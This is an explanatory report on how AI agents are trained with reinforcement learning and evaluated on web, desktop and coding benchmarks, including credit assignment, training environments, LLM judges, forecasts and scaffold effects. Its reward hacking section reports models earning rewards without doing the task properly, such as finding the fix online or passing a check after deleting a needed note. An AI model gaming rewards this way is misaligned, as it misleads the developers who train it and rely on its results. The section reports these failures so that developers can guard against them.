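change in parameters ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is the history before it. The term ∇ log p is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt went than expected. If A is negative, the update makes the actions less probable.

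*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest version, in which A is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model therefore imitates its own successful attempts and learns nothing directly from the failed ones.

Group-relative methods, of which GRPO is the best known, also use the failures. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each reward rᵢ with the others in the group:

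Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts the train errand eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Result (invented) | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the 14:30 in the right file | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Saved the 14:03, which involves a change | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Gave up after the file error | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

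The two successful attempts include a recovery from the file error, so the update makes that recovery more likely. Rarer successes get more weight. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore put a lot of effort into choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, kept a running estimate of the model's success rate on each task and favoured tasks near 50%. Without this selection, their agent's final score on a desktop benchmark was 63.7% instead of 68.7%. Reinforcement learning also needs some ability to start from, because a model that never tries the right recovery gives the algorithm nothing to reward. This is one reason most developers begin with a round of imitation.

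### One reward for hundreds of steps

In the table above, an attempt that saved the wrong train gets −0.58 for every step, including the sensible search at the beginning. The credit-assignment problem is working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame. Over many attempts the errors partly cancel out, because good actions occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But if one step ruins a 200-step attempt, the other 199 get blame they may not deserve. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks get longer.

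An older approach trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the current situation. A sharp drop in the prediction after an action suggests that the action was a mistake. ByteDance took this approach with an algorithm called PPO, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes higher and steadier rewards than with GRPO. At first, however, the value model's predictions often fell when the actual rewards rose, so ByteDance had to train it separately beforehand.

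GRPO has no value model. It typically compares an attempt with the average result from the start of the task, even at steps where the situation has become much better or worse, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Several recent methods try to assign credit more finely without a second network. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model labels some turns as critical whenever it summarises its history. The algorithm compares the labelled actions across successful and failed attempts and strengthens the learning signal for those turns. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps. The balance depends on the probability the model assigned to its own response.

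Subagents make the problem worse, since a bad report could result from the subagent's work or from the brief it received. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot AI trained only the main agent and left the subagents unchanged.

The length of actions can also distort credit. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could either click or write code. Code contains many more tokens than a click, so it dominated the updates under a standard algorithm. The share of code actions rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, and the success rate fell by about two points. Giving every step equal weight instead raised the success rate by almost four points.

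Simpler methods have worked anyway. Lv and colleagues used a version of GRPO with one reward per attempt, and so did the search study below. Poor credit assignment probably makes training on long tasks more expensive, since the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

### What the training adds in web search

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web. They first trained it to imitate runs of a larger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and then used reinforcement learning with a local search engine over about 32 million saved web pages. A language model wrote questions from sources such as Wikipedia and BBC News, and the researchers deleted the original page from the collection so that the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in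 one to seven of eight attempts.

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, the agent scored 55.6% after imitating a larger agent and 71.3% after reinforcement learning. The larger agent scored 70.9%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the agent beyond what imitation had achieved, because imitation alone had left it 15 points behind the larger one. The researchers also ran the test on the live web, so the skill wasn't specific to the saved pages.

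One run shows how an agent can recover from a failed approach after such training. The agent had to identify an author from six biographical clues and spent more than 100 steps ruling out over 20 candidates. It then searched for the strangest clue, a recurring nightmare about a wolf, and found an interview with the right author. It checked the other five clues before answering. Qu and colleagues chose this example because it went well. On BrowseComp, the benchmark the example comes from, the agent answered only 27.5% of questions correctly, even with a scaffold that summarised earlier steps.

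Reinforcement learning has improved some other search agents more and others less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that its agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reinforcement learning added only about two points on BrowseComp after two rounds of imitation training.

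### What the training adds in computer use

ByteDance built UI-TARS-2 on a model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. After imitation training, the company trained separate copies with reinforcement learning on finding information, other website tasks and browser games, then averaged their parameters into one model. Most of the non-game tasks ran in a browser, but scores also rose on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps.

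The table compares these results with those of other studies. The starting point matters because an "original" model has had none of the study's own training, while an "imitation" model has already learned from demonstrations.

| Study | Benchmark | Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | GAIA (web search) | Imitation | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Websites not seen in training | Original | 26.2% | 42.9% |
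| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | OSWorld | Imitation | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | AndroidWorld | Imitation | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Lv and colleagues | OSWorld | Original | 41.8% | 68.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | OSWorld-Verified | Imitation | 62.8% | 66.4% |

The smaller gains on OSWorld, such as four points, could partly be chance. The benchmark has 369 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points by the formula given earlier.

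Yang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of training separately. Reinforcement learning alone raised their original model's score from 46.5% to only 48.2%, while imitation alone raised it to 62.8%. The small gain from reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the 27-point gain that Lv and colleagues got from a smaller model of the same family. A likely reason is that Lv's agent used only the mouse and keyboard, which the original model could already handle, whereas Yang's agent had to learn when to switch to code. If so, imitation is the quicker way to teach a new kind of action, and reinforcement learning works best on actions that the model already tries.

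### Reasoning models and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning also changed how models reason before they act. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Such "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought before they answer. Wei and colleagues had obtained chains of thought by putting examples in the prompt, but o1 learned from the reward which kinds of reasoning lead to correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in 2025. Qu and colleagues credit it with showing that rewards for checkable answers are enough to make a model verify its own work and backtrack. Agents need these habits to recover from mistakes. Some forecasters argue that this training temporarily sped up agents' progress.

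A reasoning model can succeed more often by using more computation at run time. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the thinking version of a model started with a higher success rate than the ordinary version, but it wrote about 2,100 characters per response instead of 1,100. Another way to use more computation is to let the agent take more steps. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model that reasons between tool calls and can make 200 to 300 of them in a row. UI-TARS-2 scored higher on OSWorld when it had more steps available.

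An agent can also attempt the whole task several times. Yang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 66.4% of tasks in a single attempt and on 76.4% in at least one of three attempts. Three attempts take three times as much computation, and they help only if the user can tell which one worked.

Making an agent faster can also lower its success rate. UI-TARS-2 took 4.0 seconds per step, or more than three minutes for a task of 50 steps. ByteDance cut the time per step to 2.5 seconds by storing the model's numbers less precisely, but the OSWorld score fell from 47.5% to 44.4%.

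Training can shorten or lengthen an agent's reasoning. As UI-TARS-2 improved at operating software, it wrote less at each step, perhaps because a click often reveals more than further reasoning would. Qu and colleagues' search agent instead reasoned more and visited more pages per question as training went on.

### How training environments are made

An agent in training makes many mistakes, and on a real website it could buy the wrong product or send an email to a stranger. Real sites also change from day to day, and some block agents. Most developers therefore train agents on copies of websites. Bai and colleagues trained on live websites, with nearly 300,000 tasks, but had to keep a list of the sites that refused access.

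For search, a copy can be a collection of saved pages. Qu and colleagues' agent made 73 million searches and page visits during training, which would have cost at least $59,000 through commercial services. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) recorded real websites for a program to replay, and added sites written by a language model. A coding agent can also work from screenshots to recreate a site that the agent being trained can change. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes copies made this way with GPT-5.2, which keep the original's functions but aren't identical to it.

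*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six invented websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. Each site stores its data in a database, so programs can check there whether the agent sent an email, for example, and undo all changes before the next attempt.

For office software, Yang and colleagues could use free programs such as LibreOffice directly. They paired each program with real files that it could open. A language model explored each pairing, such as a slide deck open in a presentation program, and proposed a task. A separate agent using the same model wrote the check for that task. The researchers required every check to give no reward for the untouched starting state, so that an agent in training could not pass by doing nothing.

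Lv and colleagues had models generate more than 24,000 tasks for desktop software and kept nearly 3,000 after filtering. When their agent failed a task, a model looked for the step where the agent first went wrong and turned parts of the task into easier tasks. Adding tasks based on the agent's own runs raised the final score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

There is now a market for such environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry, who described simulated versions of Airbnb, Excel and Slack. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of Slack at about $300,000. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Many of the copies are poor. One researcher at an AI lab complained of buggy websites, written hastily with AI, that are useless for training.

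### Rewards when no program can check the result

According to Barber and Denain, mathematics and coding came first in this kind of training. Mathematics problems have known answers and hardly need an environment, and a program can run tests on code. Search questions with known answers and office tasks that leave a clear record in a file also suit this method. A program that checks whether a report is well argued is much harder to write.

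Developers then often use a language model as the judge. Bai and colleagues gave the judge a rubric, a list of facts that a successful attempt must establish. One task was to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, and its rubric had nine items, such as the date, the venue and the competition year. The agent earned a reward only if it met every item. In a comparison with human judgments on 80 attempts, the rubric made the judge less likely to pass a failed attempt, but GPT-4o as judge also rejected more successful ones. Rejecting a successful attempt is probably less harmful in training than passing a failed one, because a false pass rewards the wrong behaviour.

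For tasks on ordinary websites, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, based on the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, it scored 83.8 on F1, which penalizes both missed successes and false passes. False passes were relatively common. Training still worked, and ByteDance's explanation is that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake still reinforces some useful behaviour.

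*OpenComputer* (2026) warns that a screenshot can also look right when the underlying data is wrong, and its own checks inspect the state of the software instead. Programs that check results make mistakes too, and Lv and colleagues' programs agreed with experts in only 82.5% of the cases they examined. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable, scalable reward as a central bottleneck and proposes including the judge's known error rates in training.

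Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 grades its own work against rubrics. Moonshot keeps training it to grade using tasks with checkable answers, hoping this will also improve its grading on tasks without them.

### Reward hacking

A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In coding tasks, a model may find the solution online or look up a later version of the code with the bug already fixed. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Developers often need many rounds of corrections to close such loopholes, although Barber and Denain note that models have become less prone to exploit them.

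Less obvious faults can also survive training. If an agent deletes the note about the meeting but still passes the check for the train errand, the update makes the deletion more likely. Bai and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, in which their agent sometimes repeated a useless click several times before succeeding and the reward reinforced those clicks too. They solved it by leaving out any step that left the screen unchanged. A researcher told Barber and Denain about a similar limit in coding, where many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed. If the reward depends only on the tests, it doesn't teach the model to prefer the better designs.

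## Whether agent skill follows general language ability

Scores on ordinary language tests predict agent skill fairly well across models of very different ages and sizes, but less well among models released around the same time. The prediction is useful because testing a model as an agent can take days and cost thousands of dollars, while a set of exam questions is quick and cheap to run. Some forecasts of agent progress depend on it, because they first project general ability and then convert it into agent scores. However, the same model's agent score can change a lot with a different scaffold.

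### Extracting a general factor

Strong models tend to score well on most benchmarks, so a single number per model captures much of the variation in scores. Principal component analysis finds the most informative such number. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, using the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. These totals are the first principal component. The second component is calculated in the same way from the differences that the first doesn't capture.

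Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this method to 77 models and eight benchmarks, which included tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and writing short programs. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability because every benchmark contributes to it.

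A scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of computation spent on training it. Researchers usually train a series of models to find one, but Ruan and colleagues used models that already existed, which is why they call their laws observational. They predict a score on a new benchmark from the three components:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

S₁ to S₃ are the model's components. The researchers fit the β values and α to the scores of weaker models, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

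To test this on agents, they used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They set aside the top tenth of the models on each, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing scores. The predictions for GPT-4 on both benchmarks and for Claude 2 on AgentBench were close, although the models used for fitting were much weaker. Programming skill had the most weight in the formula. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it consists of three predictions about two models, both of which predate most of the agent training described in the previous section.

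### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a full table, but few researchers go back to run old models on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, gets around this with a method from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Whenever two benchmarks have some models in common, their scores show which benchmark is harder. Epoch AI assumes that

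expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical program estimates all three quantities at once from the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

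For example, ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. GPT-5's capability is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so on ARC-AGI the exponent is −0.21 × 4.6 = −0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it is −0.08 × 4.6 = −0.37, which gives 59%.

| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
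|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |

The formula makes the strong assumption that each model has a single capability value, although benchmarks can differ in difficulty and slope. A model expected to beat another on one benchmark is therefore expected to beat it on all of them. If agent benchmarks often reverse the order, a single number isn't enough to describe a model's capability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its domain.

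### A forecast made in February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a general factor to forecast agent scores a year ahead. Their six methods started from either a model's release date or its training computation, then predicted benchmark scores directly, through the first principal component, or through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Users of that site choose the better of two models' replies, and the ratings work like those in chess.

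A backtest on 38 models compared the methods. The models were sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
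|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component did best, but it requires scores on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo ratings because they were available for almost all leading models. They fitted a straight line to predict the best models' Elo rating from release date, then an S-shaped curve like Ruan's to predict benchmark score from that rating.

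The backtest used six benchmarks, which covered things like science questions, mathematics and following instructions. None of them required a model to act over several steps, so the backtest gives little support to the last part of the forecast, the step from chat ratings to agent skill. Some of the test periods were also only about two months long.

The forecast covered three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check whether the agent's changes work. Cybench contains cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For RE-Bench, they used METR's results for eight models.

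They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort put into prompts, tools and scaffolds to get the best performance from a model. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Strong performance expected (low / high) |
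|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in January 2028 / March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in June 2027 / December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 / no forecast |

The dates in the last column were very uncertain. The 95% interval for RE-Bench, for instance, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How the forecast turned out

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too low. In February 2026 the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models with the same simple scaffold and prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available in November 2025, solved 76.8%, 23 points more than forecast. Even the tenth-best model solved 70.0% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

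The high forecast, 87% by January 2026, was somewhat too high. *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's list of developers' results, shows top scores around that date of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in early February. Opus 4.7 passed 87% in April, about three months late.

| Model | Date | Simple scaffold | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 33% | 62.2% |
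| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to February 2026 | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | – | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 97.0% | – |

The last score comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A simple scaffold therefore reached 90% at least 16 months before the forecast date of January 2028.

The forecast's main error was to expect a large gap to remain between scores with simple and elaborate scaffolds. When both used the same model, the gap shrank from 29 points to four in about a year. Models had probably learned to do much of what the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 did for them, such as finding the faulty file, writing a test and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out reasoning models like o1.

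The forecast was therefore good for the best systems and poor for ordinary ones. This assessment doesn't apply to Cybench or RE-Bench, because developers had put much less effort into scaffolds for those benchmarks when the forecast was made.

SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a good measure of progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the benchmark "flawed" and estimates that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors. A score of 97% means that either fewer tasks are faulty than estimated, or models solve some faulty tasks for the wrong reasons, such as having seen the fix during training.

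### Similar models that differ as agents

GPT-4 was one of the best language models of 2023, yet Auto-GPT, which ran on it, often got stuck in loops. Later models also did poorly on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton University leaderboard for a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 solved 2% of the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 6%, and OpenAI's o3 solved none at a cost of $586, although all three could write fluent explanations of code. These low scores probably reflect a poor fit with the scaffold as well as weak agent skill.

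*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The versions of these models tuned to follow instructions differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. This partly reflects the limits of MMLU, because a test on which all the models score about the same can't predict differences between them. But tests of programming and mathematics also predicted the agent scores poorly.

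Qin and colleagues then turned successful agent runs into test questions. For example, a model might see the first steps of a run and have to choose the most sensible next step. Scores on these questions predicted agent performance better than the general tests did, which suggests that skill at choosing actions is part of what the general tests miss.

Agent training, such as the reinforcement learning in Lv and colleagues' study, can widen such differences. Two developers with equally good language models can end up with very different agents if only one of them does this training. Differences also remain among the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, according to the group's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

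### One model in two scaffolds

The clearest evidence that an agent's score doesn't depend only on the model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The games have no instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent can finish a game and still lose points for taking too many actions.

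Strong general models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored 7.8%.

OpenAI investigated that result and found two problems with the scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

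It is debatable whether such changes are fair. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard scaffold is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort:

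| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard scaffold at the highest. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Most of the model's apparent weakness in learning new games was due to a lack of memory.

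Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. ARC Prize lists it at 100% with the adapter in November 2026, but it scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The choice of scaffold even affects which model ranks higher. With the standard scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and beat Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). On ARC Prize's results page, Fable 5.2 has 97.7% and comes second to Astra.

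Both scores are useful. The standard scaffold is the same for all models, but it removes a form of memory that OpenAI's models have learned to rely on. The adapter is closer to what customers use, so its score probably better reflects how the model performs in practice.

The scaffold also affects programming scores, and it affects some models more than others. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. With Codex, GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano gained 15 points. Moving to a less specialised scaffold can lower scores. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), most of ten models lost between 10 and 30% of their scores on average when they worked as general agents instead of in a setup made for one kind of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost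 more than 60% on reasoning tasks.

Published comparisons often hide these differences. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model (Marie, 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*). A forecaster who mixes such figures could mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

### How much the general factor explains

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Ruan and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% comes from eight benchmarks that tested single answers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider set that includes agent tasks, and found that the first component explains only about half of the variance. The second component has high weights for computer-use and office tasks and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics.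 Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o were at the other end. The component is only borderline significant, but it separates agent skill from other skills and is consistent with Anthropic's focus on agents.

Rank correlations give a similar share. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so the order of models on one benchmark accounts for about half of the variation in their order on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). That share may be too high for comparing current models, because some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 onwards, and GPT-2 would score below a 2025 model on almost any test.

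In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 15 recent models working as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. They tried to predict each model's success from its scores on seven general abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They based each prediction only on models from other families, so predictions for Claude models used no Claude results. Together, the seven scores explained 38% of the variation in success.

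Guo and colleagues also graded the agents on different parts of the work. Planning and choosing actions were the easiest to predict from general scores, while recovering from errors and knowing when to stop were the hardest. On a 100-point scale, the three Claude models did 5 to 8 points better overall than their general scores predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 14 points worse than predicted, despite being among the best on general knowledge. Most of these gaps can't be luck, because ranking the models by their gaps gave a similar order when the researchers split the tasks into separate groups. Still, the study covers only one kind of work.

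In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted agent scores much more accurately. From nearly 60,000 ordinary test questions, they selected the 100 that best tracked models' scores on a given agent benchmark. A model's answers to those questions predicted its agent score to within four points on average, and predicted which of two models was the better agent about 85% of the time. But they chose different questions for each agent benchmark, so the result doesn't support a single general factor. They also left out only one model at a time when testing the predictions, so close relatives of that model could remain in the data. Guo's test is harder and closer to predicting how a new developer's model will do.

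General ability therefore explains roughly half of the differences in benchmark scores across a broad mix of models, and perhaps less than 40% of the differences in agent skill among recent ones. It is more useful for comparing models from distant generations than for choosing between current ones. Forecasts also depend on why the general factor exists. According to Epoch AI, models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many separate skills at once. In the second case, agent scores will keep rising with the index only as long as developers keep funding agent training.

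## Measuring web navigation and computer use

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short desktop tasks on OSWorld. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, the same model completes only 20.6%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Web browsing scores vary just as widely between benchmarks. Most of the difference comes from the tasks, but some comes from how researchers grade them, and even two scores on the same benchmark may not measure the same thing.

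### Where the tests take place

Researchers have tested web and desktop agents in four main kinds of environment.

| Environment | Examples | Usual test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated website | MiniWoB, WebShop, WebArena | A program checks the answer or the final state of the site |
| Saved pages | Mind2Web | A program compares the agent's actions with a person's |
| Live web | WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web, BrowseComp | A person or a language model judges the run, or compares the answer with a reference |
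| Full desktop | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 | A program inspects files, settings and open applications |

The train errand from earlier would be a different test in each type of environment. On a simulated railway site, the 14:30 is always the right answer, but these benchmarks cover only a few sites because someone has to build each one. Saved pages take less work to prepare and can cover many sites, but the agent can't explore beyond what someone recorded. On the live web, the agent has to handle the real timetable, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), and the right answer may change by next week. On a full desktop, the agent can also use the notes file and the programs that open it.

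### Eight benchmarks and their scores

MiniWoB (2017) consists of 100 small invented web pages with tasks such as clicking a particular button or choosing a date. As *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out, these pages are easy to control but so unlike real websites that results on them are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a real one. WebShop (2022), the simulated shop from the ReAct experiments, is closer to a real site. It has 500 test tasks, and a program compares the product the agent bought with the attributes in the request.

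Mind2Web (2023) uses saved pages from 137 real websites and has 1,341 test tasks. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent has to choose the same elements and actions as a person did. An agent that reaches the right page by another route therefore loses points, so Mind2Web scores aren't comparable with task completion rates.

WebArena (2023) lets the agent choose its own route through each task. Its 812 tasks take place on self-hosted, working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. A program checks the agent's answer, the page it ended on or the changes it made.

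WebVoyager (2024) moved to the live web, with 643 tasks on 15 websites. It used a language model to write many of the tasks and another to judge the results from screenshots. Anupam and colleagues report that its developers expected only 22.3% of the tasks to have answers that would stay the same in the short term.

OSWorld (2024) gives the agent a virtual computer with programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. Its 369 tasks take a person about two minutes each, and a program checks each result. OSWorld-Verified is a later version with corrected tasks and checks.

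Online-Mind2Web (2025) has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, partly adapted from Mind2Web. BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find. A person may need to browse for hours to answer one question. BrowseComp tests persistent searching rather than skill with forms and menus.

For each benchmark, the table gives the best score its creators first published and a later score. The later scores for WebArena, WebVoyager and BrowseComp come from Steel, a company that provides browsers for agents and tracks their results. The later OSWorld score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the later Online-Mind2Web score comes from Browser Use, which makes the agent that achieved it. The table omits MiniWoB and Mind2Web because it covers only benchmarks with comparable completion rates.

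| Benchmark | Tasks | People | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 500 | 59.6% | 29.1% (2022) | 40.0% (2022, ReAct) |
| WebArena | 812 | 78.2% | 14.4% (2023) | 74.3% (listed 2026) |
| WebVoyager | 643 | – | 59.1% (2024) | 98.5% (listed 2026) |
| OSWorld | 369 | 72.4% | 12.2% (2024) | 90.2% (August 2026, Verified) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | – | 61.3% (2025) | 97% (2026) |
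| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 29.2% | 51.5% (2025) | 92.2% (listed 2026) |

Most of these benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best agents have little room left to improve. Tests of office software in a browser are also saturated, with the best agents scoring 98% on 52 tasks from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026).

The human baselines need careful interpretation. The 29.2% for BrowseComp is the share of questions that people solved before giving up, which they could do after two hours. On OSWorld, an agent from the company Simular scored 72.6% in December 2025. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) describes it as the first to beat the human baseline of 72.36%, but a lead of a quarter of a point on 369 tasks is far too small to show that the agent is better than people. The scores of August 2026 are clearly above the baseline.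 Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without writing code or reading the accessibility tree, so the top agent's 90.2% doesn't depend mainly on such extra channels.

### OSWorld 2.0: tasks of an hour or more

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on longer tasks, because a score of 90% on two-minute tasks doesn't show how well an agent would handle an afternoon's work. It contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the first version.

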